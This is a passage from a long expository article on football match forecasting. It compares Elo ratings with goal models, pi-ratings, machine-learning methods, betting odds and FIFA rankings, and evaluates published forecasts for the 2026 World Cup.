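| Total | 1,887 | +£57.62 |

The total profit was 3.1% of the money staked. The bets lost money in two of the five seasons, and they lost £2.54 in total over the four seasons other than 2008–09.

Luck could easily explain a profit of this size. About a third of the bets won, at average odds of 3.14, so the result of a single £1 bet has a standard deviation of about £1.48. For 1,887 independent bets, the standard error of the total is about £64, more than the profit. A 95% interval for the true return runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 10%.

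The profit also depends on getting the best odds. Constantinou and Fenton used the highest odds that any bookmaker offered on each result, which removes much of the bookmakers' usual margin. A real bettor would need accounts with many bookmakers and have to place each bet before the odds changed. If the winning bets had paid 3% less, the profit would have disappeared. In Wunderlich and Memmert's data, the average bookmaker's margin on Premier League matches was about twice that.

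Constantinou and Fenton note that the profit from their pi-ratings came from bets at long odds. The favourite–longshot bias makes these the worst bets on average, so the pi-ratings must have been either very good at picking winning outsiders or lucky. Hvattum and Arntzen's two versions of Elo did worse in the same betting test, but this is weak evidence that pi-ratings are more accurate, since a few winning outsiders can change which system does best.

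Heino and Sillanpää also found no betting strategy that reliably made money, although their Elo model was about as accurate as the average odds. They concluded that the market was slightly inefficient, but not enough for a statistical model to exploit consistently.

A convincing claim of profit would need many more bets. If a strategy really earned 3.1% per bet at odds like these, its profit would take about 9,400 bets to reach two standard errors, or 25 Premier League seasons with a bet on every match.

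## How Elo compares with goal models, other ratings and machine learning

Part of the betting market's lead over Elo comes from better information. Goal models and most rival ratings use past results, as Elo does, so comparing them with Elo shows how much a better method can improve forecasts using much the same data.

### From expected goals to a forecast

A goal model starts with a forecast of each team's goals. In the version that Maher introduced in 1982, every team has an attack rating and a defence rating, and the home team gets a bonus h:

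log(home team's expected goals) = home attack − away defence + h

log(away team's expected goals) = away attack − home defence

Suppose the home team has an attack rating of 0.30, the home bonus is 0.27, and the other three ratings are all 0.10. The first line gives 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.47, so the home team is expected to score e^0.47 ≈ 1.6 goals. The second gives 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the visitors are expected to score e^0 = 1 goal.

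The model treats goals as random events, so each team's total follows a Poisson distribution. A team with λ expected goals scores exactly k with probability

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The home team therefore scores exactly once 32.3% of the time, and the visitors fail to score 36.8% of the time. If the two totals are independent, the chance of a 1–0 home win is 0.323 × 0.368, or 11.9%. Adding up the probabilities of the scorelines for each result gives 51.3% for a home win, 25.0% for a draw and 23.7% for an away win.

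Independent goals tend to produce too few low-scoring draws. Dixon and Coles published a correction in 1997 that multiplies the probabilities of four scores and leaves the others alone. If λ_H and λ_A are the expected goals and ρ (rho) sets the strength of the correction, the multipliers are

- 0–0: 1 − λ_H × λ_A × ρ
- 1–0: 1 + λ_A × ρ
- 0–1: 1 + λ_H × ρ
- 1–1: 1 − ρ

The table applies them to the same match with ρ = −0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

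| Score | Independent goals | Multiplier | Dixon–Coles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 7.4% | 1.16 | 8.6% |
| 1–0 | 11.9% | 0.90 | 10.7% |
| 0–1 | 7.4% | 0.84 | 6.2% |
| 1–1 | 11.9% | 1.10 | 13.1% |
| All others | 61.4% | 1 | 61.4% |

The correction raises the chance of a draw from 25.0% to 27.4% and lowers each team's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points. The home team's expected score stays at 0.638, so the correction has much the same effect as the draw parameter in Davidson's model.

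### Letting strengths change

Forecasters usually fit a goal model's ratings by finding the values that make past scores most probable. Maher assumed that a team's strength was constant. Dixon and Coles gave older matches less weight, multiplying the weight of a match played t days ago by e^(−αt). Hubáček (2024), in *Sport prediction market modeling with portfolio optimization*, found that α = 0.002 worked best on a large set of league matches, and two earlier studies had settled on almost the same value. With α = 0.002, a match has 48% of its original weight after one year and 11% after three.

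This weighting discounts old matches at about the same rate as an Elo rating with a low K. With α = 0.002, the weights have a time constant of 500 days, or about 52 matches for a club that plays 38 a year. An Elo rating has the same time constant when K is about 13, close to the 14 that Wunderlich and Memmert chose for their results-based version.

Other goal models directly describe how a team's strength changes. In a random walk, a team's strength before each match equals its previous strength plus a small random change. An autoregressive model also pulls each strength back towards an average, so the effect of an unusually good spell fades unless new results support it.

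Later researchers also dropped the assumption that the two teams' goals are independent. The bivariate Poisson model adds the same random number of goals to both teams' totals, which makes draws more likely for the same expected goals. Weibull models let the number of goals vary more or less than a Poisson distribution allows. According to Hubáček's review, two studies found that dependence between the teams' goals had little effect on forecasts of new matches.

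One of those studies also found that a single strength rating for each team forecast results as well as separate attack and defence ratings. The equations become

log(home team's expected goals) = home strength − away strength + h

log(away team's expected goals) = away strength − home strength

This version is close to Elo because the forecast depends only on one gap between the teams. Like Elo, it can't distinguish two cautious teams from two attacking ones.

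### Pi-ratings

Pi-ratings also use goals, but they update after each match as Elo does. Every team has a home rating and an away rating, and zero represents an average team. Constantinou and Fenton convert a rating R into an expected goal difference against an average opponent:

10^(|R|/3) − 1, with a minus sign in front if R is negative

Suppose the home team has a home rating of 1.6 and the visitors have an away rating of −1.2. Against average opponents, the home team should win by 2.41 goals and the visitors should lose by 1.51, so the forecast is a home win by 3.93 goals. If the match ends 4–1, the home team's winning margin is three goals, 0.93 less than forecast.

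Before updating the ratings, the system shrinks the error to 3 × log₁₀(1 + error), here 0.85, so a four-goal error counts only 2.3 times as much as a one-goal error. With the learning rate of 0.035 that Constantinou and Fenton found best, the home team's home rating falls by 0.030, from 1.60 to 1.57. Its away rating falls by 70% as much, and the visitors' ratings rise correspondingly. The home team therefore loses rating points despite winning 4–1, which can't happen in ordinary Elo.

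The 70% carry-over also came from tuning, on ten Premier League seasons. Cutting it to 5%, which makes a team's home and away ratings almost separate, raised the mean squared error in goal difference only from 2.625 to 2.651. Separate ratings let home advantage differ between clubs, but a club's home results are also quite informative about how it will play away.

Constantinou and Fenton concluded from a betting test on 1,900 Premier League matches that pi-ratings were considerably better than Hvattum and Arntzen's two versions of Elo. To make forecasts, they sorted earlier matches into 28 bands by rating gap and used the share of wins, draws and defeats in each band. They also made the test fairer by retuning Elo on their own training data. But they compared the systems only by betting profit, so their conclusion still needed to be tested with a proper scoring rule on many more matches.

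### Nine models on the same matches

Hubáček ran such a test on the public collection of league results presented in *The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning* (Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues, 2018). An updated version held 218,916 results from 52 leagues. Hubáček rebuilt four goal models and five rating systems, tuned them on matches before July 2010 and tested them on 91,155 later ones. Hubáček refitted the goal models, which used a single strength for each team, after every league round. The ratings changed after every match, and a multinomial logit converted them into probabilities.

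The Elo version in this test used goal margins. Its rivals included three less familiar systems:

- **Berrar ratings** predict each team's goals from attack and defence ratings, with a ceiling of five goals.
- **Steph ratings** extend Glicko and did well in a chess forecasting contest.
- **Gaussian-OD ratings** add attack and defence to TrueSkill, a system for matching players of the computer game Halo.

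Hubáček then tested his own machine learning model on the same matches. It used gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The inputs included pi-ratings, long-term scoring records, recent form, rest days and the league table, all calculated from results and dates.

The last row of the table is a naive forecast that gives every match a 45.4% chance of a home win, 27.1% of a draw and 27.5% of an away win, which are the frequencies in Dubitzky and colleagues' original collection. The forecast's scores are approximate because the frequencies in the test matches may have differed slightly.

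| Forecast | Log loss | RPS | Share of the boosted trees' log-loss gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.0215 | 0.2093 | 100% |
| Berrar ratings | 1.0246 | 0.2101 | 93% |
| Bivariate Poisson | 1.0251 | 0.2103 | 92% |
| Independent Poisson | 1.0254 | 0.2103 | 91% |
| Pi-ratings | 1.0258 | 0.2103 | 91% |
| Elo | 1.0263 | 0.2105 | 90% |
| Steph ratings | 1.0291 | 0.2114 | 83% |
| Gaussian-OD ratings | 1.0347 | 0.2134 | 71% |
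| Naive forecast | 1.067 | 0.224 | 0% |

The two Weibull models scored between independent Poisson and Elo. Pi-ratings beat Elo by 0.0002 in RPS, far less than expected from Constantinou and Fenton's betting results. By the earlier rule of thumb, two standard errors is about 0.0005 for this many matches. The boosted trees' lead of 0.0012 over Elo is therefore probably real, but the small differences among Elo, pi-ratings and the Poisson models may not be.

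In Shelopugin and Sirotkin's 2026 comparison on domestic club matches, Dixon–Coles had a clearer advantage over Elo, with a log loss of 0.5843 against 0.5909 on their averaged yes-or-no measure.

Rating systems did better than goal models in the first third of the season, but goal models took a small lead later. Hubáček attributes the early advantage to ratings adapting faster after summer transfers. The test left out the first five rounds of every season, when this advantage might have been largest. The boosted trees led throughout, by the widest margin early in the season.

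### The Soccer Prediction Challenges

The 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge required forecasts before the matches began, so knowledge of the results could not influence them. Entrants could train only on the organisers' data and had about a week to work with the final version. The 206 matches came from 26 leagues, and each team appeared only once.

The next table shows the leading forecasts, two naive baselines and three forecasts that were not part of the contest. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* gives the scores for the odds and for an Elo model that Robberechts and Davis tested later, and notes that the organisers obtained their own best score after the contest ended.

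| Forecast | RPS | Improvement on overall frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Betting odds, scored later | 0.2020 | 10.7% |
| Elo with ordered logit, scored later | 0.2035 | 10.0% |
| Boosted trees with Berrar ratings, scored later | 0.2054 | 9.2% |
| Boosted trees with pi-ratings and other inputs, first place | 0.2063 | 8.8% |
| Bayesian network with pi-ratings, second place | 0.2083 | 7.9% |
| Bradley–Terry and Poisson models, third place | 0.2087 | 7.7% |
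| Frequencies in each league | 0.2255 | 0.3% |
| Overall frequencies | 0.2261 | 0% |

The top two entries both used pi-ratings as inputs, and the organisers' best model also used ratings. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) describes the third-placed entry and compares versions of the Bradley–Terry model behind Elo with a Poisson model. Machine learning did not guarantee accurate forecasts, as three of the nine entrants scored above 0.39, far worse than the naive forecasts.

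The runner-up, *Dolores* (Constantinou, 2018), had much in common with Elo. It used pi-ratings with a form adjustment that moved a team's rating further after a run of surprisingly good or bad results. A Bayesian network then forecast each match from past matches in any country with a similar rating gap. Guadalajara against Tijuana in Mexico and Maccabi Haifa against Beitar Jerusalem in Israel had nearly the same gap, so the model gave both home teams a 38% chance of winning, with 27% for a draw and 35% for an away win.

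Hubáček, whose team won the contest, measured how much other inputs added to pi-ratings. On matches from 2010 onwards in the contest's leagues, the boosted trees had an RPS of 0.2067 with pi-ratings alone, 0.2061 with long-term records and a network-based rating added, and 0.2055 with every input, an improvement of only 0.6% over pi-ratings alone.

The simple Elo model scored 0.2035, better than any entry, but this does not prove that it was the best model. Its lead over the winner was 0.0028, well below the threshold of about 0.010 for 206 matches.

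The same caution applies to a later claim for machine learning. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* reports an RPS of 0.1925 on the 206 matches from 2017 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, with pi-ratings. That would beat the betting odds by 0.0095, still slightly below the threshold, and the researchers worked on it after the results were public. The review calls CatBoost with pi-ratings the best available method for goals-only data, but 206 matches are too few to establish that.

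A second contest, in 2023, tested newer methods on 714 matches from 43 leagues (Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky, 2024, *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*). Entrants could use any public data. The betting odds came first with an RPS of 0.2063, 7.8% better than forecasts based on each league's historical frequencies.

The organisers' best model, a small neural network that they finished after the deadline, scored 0.2113. Their k-nearest neighbours model, which finds the most similar past matches and counts their results, was submitted in time and scored 0.2117. Both models used six inputs from the teams' recent results and improved on the historical frequencies by between 5% and 6%. Berrar and colleagues did not include an Elo forecast, so their comparison can't show whether either model would have beaten one.

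*Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models* (Yeung, 2024) describes an entry that had compared well with the 2017 models on past data. But in the 2023 contest it came 16th with an RPS of 0.2195, only about 2% better than the historical frequencies.

### Why the scores are so close

These methods use nearly the same evidence. A team that keeps winning by several goals will rise in Elo with goal margins, in pi-ratings and in a Poisson model. The methods differ mainly in how quickly they discount old matches and how they treat large wins. Hubáček measured the divergence between their forecasts, where zero means identical probabilities. It averaged 0.024 between Elo and pi-ratings, 0.051 between Elo and the independent Poisson model, and between 0.009 and 0.023 among the four goal models.

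Inputs with no explicit rating also covered a similar stretch of history. Berrar and colleagues tuned the number of recent matches used in their k-nearest neighbours method. They had expected to need between 5 and 15 per team, but the best average across 44 leagues came from 40, more than a typical season. The results in a plain average of 40 matches are about 20 matches old on average, the same as those behind an Elo rating with K = 35.

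Chance makes much of the remaining difference hard to see. Suppose the true probabilities for a long series of matches are 46% for a home win, 28% for a draw and 26% for an away win. A forecaster who knows them exactly will average an RPS of 0.220. One who gives 51%, 28% and 21% is wrong by five points on both teams' chances, yet will average 0.223. A five-point improvement is large for any model, but it lowers the score by only about 1%.

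Because the leading scores in 2017 were so close, Dubitzky and colleagues suggested that an RPS of about 0.207 might be near the limit for forecasts based on results alone. That figure depends on the 206 matches they used. Elo later scored 0.2035 on the same matches, while Hubáček's best model scored 0.2093 on a much larger set.

### Elo when its assumptions are wrong

Elo assumes that one number can describe a competitor's strength, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must also be better than C. Tang, Wang and Jin (*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, 2025) tested the underlying Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets of games and other contests, none of them football. They estimated ratings from some of the games, then checked whether those ratings added information to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the rest. If the model were correct, the ratings would add nothing beyond chance. They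 rejected the model in all eight datasets.

They then compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill with two richer systems. Vector ratings give each player several numbers, so they can represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. The pairwise method records a separate win rate for every pair of players. The table shows the average log loss in five of the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two AI chatbots gave the better answer.

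| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Vector ratings | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | Not reported |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

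Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill gave the best forecasts in all six datasets with about 200 games per player or fewer. The richer systems were clearly better only in Hearthstone, a card game. Chatbot Arena had even more games per competitor, but Glicko and Elo stayed slightly ahead there. Tang and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the richer systems did better when the Bradley–Terry model was wrong and players had enough games.

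They explain this as a trade-off between two sources of error. A simple model has a larger built-in error because it can't represent everything about the players, but a richer model has more parameters to estimate and so more estimation error. Estimation error matters more when there are few games per player.

Football is much closer to the sparse datasets. In a league of 20 clubs, each of the 190 pairs meets twice a season, and the clubs change between seasons. Hearthstone had about 178 games for every pair. A football forecaster is therefore unlikely to learn that one club has a special advantage over another.

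The study is less informative about goal models and boosted trees. Its richer systems were designed to learn more from the same wins and defeats, whereas a goal model also uses the scores. Boosted trees can learn general patterns from thousands of clubs at once, so they need less data from each. Hubáček's results support this, as one model for all leagues had a better RPS (0.2055) than separate models for each league (0.2081 on average).

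### Choosing a model, or combining two

Elo is simple and easy to check, needs only match results, and is only slightly less accurate than more complex methods. In Hubáček's test, the boosted trees raised the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results from 35.8% to 36.0%. A forecaster who wants that gain has to build and maintain dozens of inputs, and will find it harder to explain why a particular forecast changed.

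A goal model is better than an Elo rating for questions about goals, such as the exact score, the chance of more than two goals, or goal difference in a simulated league table. An Elo rating needs an extra model to forecast any of these.

Richer data may improve forecasts more than using results in a more elaborate way. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* rates each team's attack and defence by shots and corners, separately for home and away matches. If a home team usually takes 14 shots and its visitors usually allow 12, the forecast is 13 shots for the home team. An ordered logit then turns the difference between the two teams' predicted figures into a forecast of the result. These forecasts added information even to the betting odds. But the statistics were available for only 54% of the 143,672 matches in the study's 22 leagues, while Elo could have rated the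 teams in all of them. Squad values and ratings of individual players can also add information that is missing from past results.

Averaging an Elo forecast with a goal model's forecast is a simple way to use both. If d_H and d_A are the differences between their probabilities for a home win and an away win, the RPS of the average forecast is

mean of the two RPS values − (d_H² + d_A²)/8

The average therefore can't score worse than the mean of the two forecasts' scores. In Hubáček's test, Elo had an RPS of 0.2105 and the independent Poisson model 0.2103. An equal average would have beaten both if the two models' home-win and away-win probabilities typically differed by more than about two percentage points. The divergence between their forecasts implies a larger difference. If it was five points, averaging would have improved the RPS by about 0.0006, half of the boosted trees' lead over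 Elo.

Hubáček did not test such an average, but thought that adding a Poisson model's expected goals to the boosted trees would probably improve them. Adding several similar ratings might not help, because their forecasts are so alike. He also doubted that combining more models based on scores could match the accuracy of the bookmakers, whose odds were more accurate than his boosted trees across more than 22,000 matches.

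## How well ratings forecast national teams and World Cups

Ratings of national teams can be tested on forecasts of hundreds of ordinary internationals or of a single tournament. Across ordinary internationals, Elo clearly beat FIFA's old ranking. A single tournament attracts far more attention but has too few matches to show which of two good models is better.

### FIFA's old formula

From 2006 to 2018, FIFA awarded points for each match by multiplying four numbers, which Lasek and colleagues describe in detail:

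points = M × I × T × C

- M is the result: 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a defeat (2 and 1 after a penalty shoot-out).
- I is the importance of the match, from 1 for a friendly to 4 for a World Cup match.
- T is the strength of the opponent: 200 minus its place in the ranking, with 200 for the leader and 50 for every team from 150th down.
- C is the average of the two teams' confederation weights, which ran from 0.85 to 1.

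FIFA calculated a team's average points per match for each of the last four years, then added the four averages with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from the latest year to the earliest.

Under the formula, a win could lower a team's average. Suppose a European team has averaged 800 points over nine matches this year and then beats another European team, ranked 50th, in a friendly. The win earns 3 × 1 × 150 × 1 = 450 points and lowers the year's average to 765. A draw with the same opponent at a World Cup would have earned 600. A defeat earned nothing, whoever the opponent was. The formula also ignored home advantage and margin of victory, and it halved a result's weight exactly one year after the match.

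### The test against Elo

Lasek and colleagues collected international matches from July 2006 onwards. They used 726 matches from 2010–11 to tune the systems that needed tuning and 979 matches from April 2011 to May 2012 for the final test. The FIFA ranking doesn't produce forecasts, so they derived them from a logistic curve fitted to earlier matches, with a scale and a home advantage chosen to suit the ranking's points. The Elo systems kept their standard formula, with 100 points for home advantage, so any benefit from this difference would have gone to the FIFA ranking.

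The two main versions of Elo they tested were World Football Elo and the formula that FIFA was already using for women's teams. The FIFA formula has a K of 15 to 60 and gives the loser a small share of the score after a narrow defeat (0.15 after a 1–0). The rivals included a least-squares rating, which finds the numbers that best explain the goal margins of the last four years, and The Power Rank, a commercial system with an unpublished method.

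The table shows the log loss and squared error of the expected scores, so these figures are not comparable with scores for three-way forecasts. The published log losses appear to be natural-log values multiplied by 2.303, so the table shows them divided by 2.303.

| System | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four of the best systems | 0.537 | 0.122 |
| World Football Elo | 0.549 | 0.127 |
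| FIFA women's formula, starting from FIFA's 2006 points | 0.550 | 0.127 |
| Least squares with home advantage | 0.551 | 0.127 |
| The Power Rank | 0.553 | 0.129 |
| World Football Elo formula, all teams at 1500 in 2006 | 0.576 | 0.137 |
| FIFA men's ranking, updated daily | 0.594 | 0.144 |
| FIFA women's formula, all teams at 1500 in 2006 | 0.595 | 0.145 |
| Expected score of 0.5 in every match | 0.693 | 0.190 |

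World Football Elo's log loss was about 8% lower than the FIFA ranking's. Elo's improvement over a forecast of 0.5 for every match was nearly 50% larger than the FIFA ranking's.

Part of this lead came from a longer match history. World Football Elo's ratings drew on decades of results, while FIFA's ranking used four years. When Lasek and colleagues started every team at 1500 in 2006, the women's formula did no better than the official men's ranking, even after about five years of matches. But the longer history can't explain the whole lead, because least squares used the same four years as FIFA and came within 0.002 of the best Elo score. FIFA's formula left out useful information from those years, including goal margins. When the researchers replaced the graded scores in the women's formula with plain wins, draws and defeats, its log loss rose from 0.550 to 0.562, which removed about a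 quarter of its lead.

Lasek and colleagues call Elo's lead over FIFA statistically significant, but the intervals they base this on look wrong. They are equally wide for log loss and squared error, although the published log losses are about ten times larger. The lead is probably still real. If the expected scores from Elo and FIFA typically differed by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the difference in squared error would be at most about 0.005 by MacKay's bound, and the actual difference was 0.017.

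FIFA's 2018 men's formula has the same basic form as the women's one but leaves out goal margins and home advantage. The evidence on it is less direct, because Szczecinski and Roatis compared the new formula only with variants of itself, not with the old formula on the same matches. They measured a squared error of 0.134 for the new formula, lower than the old ranking's 0.144, but the two figures come from different matches and different forecasting methods.

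### From match probabilities to a title forecast

Forecasting who will win a World Cup requires a simulation, because a team's chance of winning depends on which opponents it meets. The simulation draws a random score for every group match from the forecast probabilities, works out the group tables, fills the knockout bracket and simulates the remaining matches through to the final. This is repeated thousands of times, and a team that wins 15% of the simulated tournaments is given a 15% chance of the title.

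Rezaei and Samadi simulated the 2026 World Cup 5,000 times. With that many runs, an estimated 16% chance of winning the title has a standard error of about half a percentage point from simulation randomness alone. Using 100,000 runs would reduce this to about a tenth of a point but would not correct errors in the ratings.

When a simulated knockout match ended in a draw, Rezaei and Samadi picked the winner by coin toss. A team's chance of advancing is then its chance of winning plus half its chance of drawing, which is exactly its Elo expected score. The rule for estimating the chance of a draw, which is so important for forecasts of single matches, therefore doesn't affect a team's chance of advancing.

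Rating errors matter more. The 2026 tournament had five knockout rounds, so a team with a 70% chance in each of them would win the title with probability

0.70⁵ = 17%

With a 65% chance in each round, the figure is

0.65⁵ = 12%

A difference of five percentage points per match cuts the team's title chance by almost a third. On Elo's 400-point scale, that difference is about 40 rating points, the typical error of a settled rating with K = 20. If the same team were underrated by 40 points instead, its true title chance would be 23%. The error doesn't cancel from round to round because the simulation uses the same wrong rating every time.

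The format also changes the odds. With four knockout rounds, as in the 32-team World Cups, a team with a 70% chance of winning each knockout match would have had a 24% chance of winning all four. Zeileis (2026), in *Football meets machine learning*, notes that eight of the twelve third-placed teams qualified in 2026. They could come from 495 different combinations of groups, which made every team's route harder to predict.

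### Working backwards from the odds

Bookmakers offer odds on the champion months ahead, and these already include the effect of an easy or difficult draw. Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010) devised a way to remove that effect. They took the margin out of many bookmakers' odds and averaged the resulting title chances. Then they searched for the team strengths that would reproduce those averages in a simulated tournament.

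Betting odds forecast Euro 2008 better than either Elo or FIFA ratings. According to Lasek and colleagues, the comparison used the rank correlation between each forecast's order of the teams and the final standings. The result fits the evidence from club football but is weak by itself, because there were only 16 teams, none played more than six matches, and a single shoot-out could move a team several places in the standings.

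### The forecasts for 2026

The 2026 World Cup, in the United States, Canada and Mexico, had 48 teams and 104 matches. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final. England finished third and France fourth.

Rezaei and Samadi's forecast relied most heavily on Elo. They took the rating gap between two teams in each of the last six months, reduced those six numbers to two, and fed those into a Poisson goal model along with recent scoring. They reasoned that a team whose rating has been rising may be better than an equally rated team in decline. Their model gave Spain the best chance of winning the title at 16.5%, followed by Argentina at 16.0% and France at 14.0%.

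The model behind this order has problems, although the order looks impressive in hindsight. On the 128 matches of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups, Rezaei and Samadi's simpler models, which used current Elo ratings, had an RPS of between 0.212 and 0.219. They report that adding the rating history cut this to 0.127, an improvement of 40%. Even the betting market usually beats a good rating by only a few per cent. One of the inputs is each team's rating for the month of the match, and if that rating dates from the end of the month, it already includes the result. Rezaei and Samadi state that all their inputs predate the match, but such a large gain is hard to explain otherwise.

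Their published tables also contradict each other. The match forecasts give the United States a 15% chance of beating Paraguay, 12% against Australia and 8% against Turkey. Including draws, those forecasts imply a 39% chance of earning at least two points, and a team with fewer almost never qualifies. Yet in the tournament table, the United States reaches the round of 32 in 66% of simulations. The model treated every match as if it were at a neutral venue, so the three hosts got no home advantage.

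Zeileis and colleagues used Elo only as a minor input. Their forecast combined four main measures of strength:

- results from the last eight years, with recent matches counting more
- odds from 24 bookmakers, converted into strengths by Leitner and colleagues' method
- ratings of individual players, based on the goal difference while each was on the pitch
- the average market value of each squad

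The researchers used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to combine these measures with minor inputs such as Elo ratings, FIFA rankings and national income. They trained it on only about 535 matches, from the men's World Cups and European Championships from 2006 to 2024. The small sample helps explain why they first condensed most of their data into four strong measures. Spain was the favourite with a 14.5% chance of winning, followed by England and France on 12.4% and Germany on 11.2%. Germany's chances were higher than most bookmakers' odds implied, and Brazil's and Argentina's were lower.

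Other forecasters favoured much the same teams. myKhel's *FIFA World Cup 2026* reports that economists at Goldman Sachs made Spain favourite, using a statistical model built on decades of football data. *Media Coverage of the FIFA World Cup 2026 Prediction Project* describes a project that combined Elo ratings, the Dixon–Coles goal model and random forests, and put Argentina slightly ahead of Spain, at about 14% to 13%. UAnalyse, a small forecasting site, ranked all four semi-finalists in its top five for the title, but later moved Spain down the list.

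### How the forecasts did match by match

The most useful published scores come from *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models. It collected probabilities from seven models before each of the 104 matches and scored them against the result after 90 minutes. The Brier scores in the table are summed over the three possible results.

| Forecast | Brier score |
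|---|---|
| Best language model, with web search, two hours before kick-off | 0.497 |
| Closing betting odds | 0.498 |
| Seven language models, a day before kick-off | 0.506 to 0.546 |
| One-third for each result | 0.667 |

The best model's lead over the odds is far too small to be meaningful. That model may also have relied on the market, since the language models cited betting odds much more often when they could search the web. A day before kick-off, the average score was 0.512 with web search and 0.535 without it. *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) mentions a separate test of four AI agents on the same tournament, in which none beat the betting market on the Brier score.

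Other evaluations counted how often the most likely result in a forecast came true. In *WorldCupArena*, this happened in 68.3% of matches for the bookmaker BetVictor, 65.4% for the prediction market Polymarket, 69.7% for a group of football fans and between 58.6% and 70.7% for 13 language-model systems. The sets of matches differed somewhat, and with about 100 matches each, the percentages have standard errors of nearly five points, so their order means little. UAnalyse's most likely result came true in 62 of the 104 matches, or 60%.

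Favourites do better when a draw is impossible. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used Polymarket prices to identify the favourite in each group and knockout tie, and these favourites won 35 of the 44.

None of these comparisons includes an Elo forecast, so they can't show how far Elo was behind the odds in 2026. Even with an Elo forecast, one tournament would probably have too few matches to measure the gap reliably. If the market's lead were the same for national teams as in the Premier League test of adaptive Glicko-2, it would take about 1,050 matches for the lead to reach two standard errors, which is about ten World Cups of 104 matches, or 40 years.

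A single upset can have a large effect on a tournament's average score. Rezaei and Samadi, for example, gave Spain an 86% chance of beating Cape Verde and a 10% chance of drawing. That forecast has a log loss of 0.15 if Spain wins and 2.29 if the match is drawn. Over 104 matches, the difference adds 0.021 to the average, which is more than the gap between results-based Elo and the odds in Wunderlich and Memmert's club data. An upset like this worsens most forecasters' scores at once, so it matters less when those scores are compared match by match.

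### Why the champion is a poor test

The economist Joachim Klement became known for a model that named the winners of the 2014, 2018 and 2022 World Cups. *El modelo matemático que acertó tres campeones del mundo falla* (Jaramillo Palacio, 2026) reported on 1 July, during the first knockout round of the 2026 tournament, that several of the model's projections had already failed.

We can learn little about forecasting skill from either the streak or the miss. Favourites at recent World Cups have had around a 15% chance of winning, so even a perfect model would usually name the wrong team. Someone who picks a team with a 15% chance each time has a 0.3% chance of being right three times running. Among 1,000 forecasters choosing independently, three or four would manage this by luck, and those are the ones newspapers cover. Before the 2026 tournament, for example, Euronews' *World Cup 2026* (2026)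 introduced a group of market analysts as the people who had "called it twice".

A streak of correct picks is still some evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster names the champion 18% of the time and an unskilled one 12%. Three correct picks in a row are 3.4 times as likely from the skilled forecaster, and a miss on the fourth attempt lowers this ratio only to 3.1. But these ratios apply to a forecaster chosen in advance, not to one who became famous because of the streak.

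The record of Zeileis's group looks more ordinary, with its favourite winning two of four World Cups. Its favourite won the women's tournament in 2019, but not the men's in 2022 or the women's in 2023 (Zeileis 2026). The 2022 favourite was Brazil, with about a 15% chance of winning, according to the Technical University of Munich. In 2026 the group's favourite, Spain, won. The different results do not mean that the forecasts were bad in 2022 and 2023 and became good in 2026.

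The next table gives the log loss of the 2026 forecasts on the champion alone.

| Forecast | Spain's title chance | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and Samadi | 16.5% | 1.80 |
| Zeileis and colleagues | 14.5% | 1.93 |
| Elo, Dixon–Coles and random forests | 13% | 2.04 |
| Equal chance for all 48 teams | 2.1% | 3.87 |

Spain's victory was only 1.14 times as likely under Rezaei and Samadi's forecast as under Zeileis's. This is almost no evidence for preferring one over the other, and it can't outweigh the doubts about the model at the top of the table. Spain's win does count against the equal-chance forecast, but there was already enough reason to reject that forecast before the tournament.

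A language model can pick the right champion without forecasting matches better than other models. Shianifar and Faiud asked ten AI assistants to predict the whole tournament before it began. The only one to pick Spain, the eventual champion, got 42 of the 72 group results right, which tied for the lowest total. The assistant with the most correct group results, 46, had picked Argentina.

Favourites also did unusually well at the 2026 tournament. In Rezaei and Samadi's simulation, the four teams most likely to reach the semi-finals were Spain, Argentina, France and Brazil. On average, only 1.3 of these teams got there in the simulation, but three did in reality. All 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* predicted the same four semi-finalists and missed only England. Almost any forecast that stayed close to the favourites would have looked good, whether or not its ratings were accurate.

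## Stale ratings after squads and conditions change

Because Elo uses only results, a club that sells its best striker in July starts August with the rating it had in May. Ratings are similarly slow to reflect a long injury or a change of coach. Settings such as home advantage can also go out of date, because forecasters fit them to past seasons.

### How long the error lasts

Suppose a club loses 100 points of true strength in one summer, enough to cost it about 11 league points over a season in Davidson's model. With K = 20, the time constant derived earlier is about 35 matches, so after n matches the rating is still too high by

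100 × e^(−n/35)

The rating error is 75 points after 10 matches and 34 after a 38-match season. If nothing else changes, it falls to 11 points by the end of the second season.

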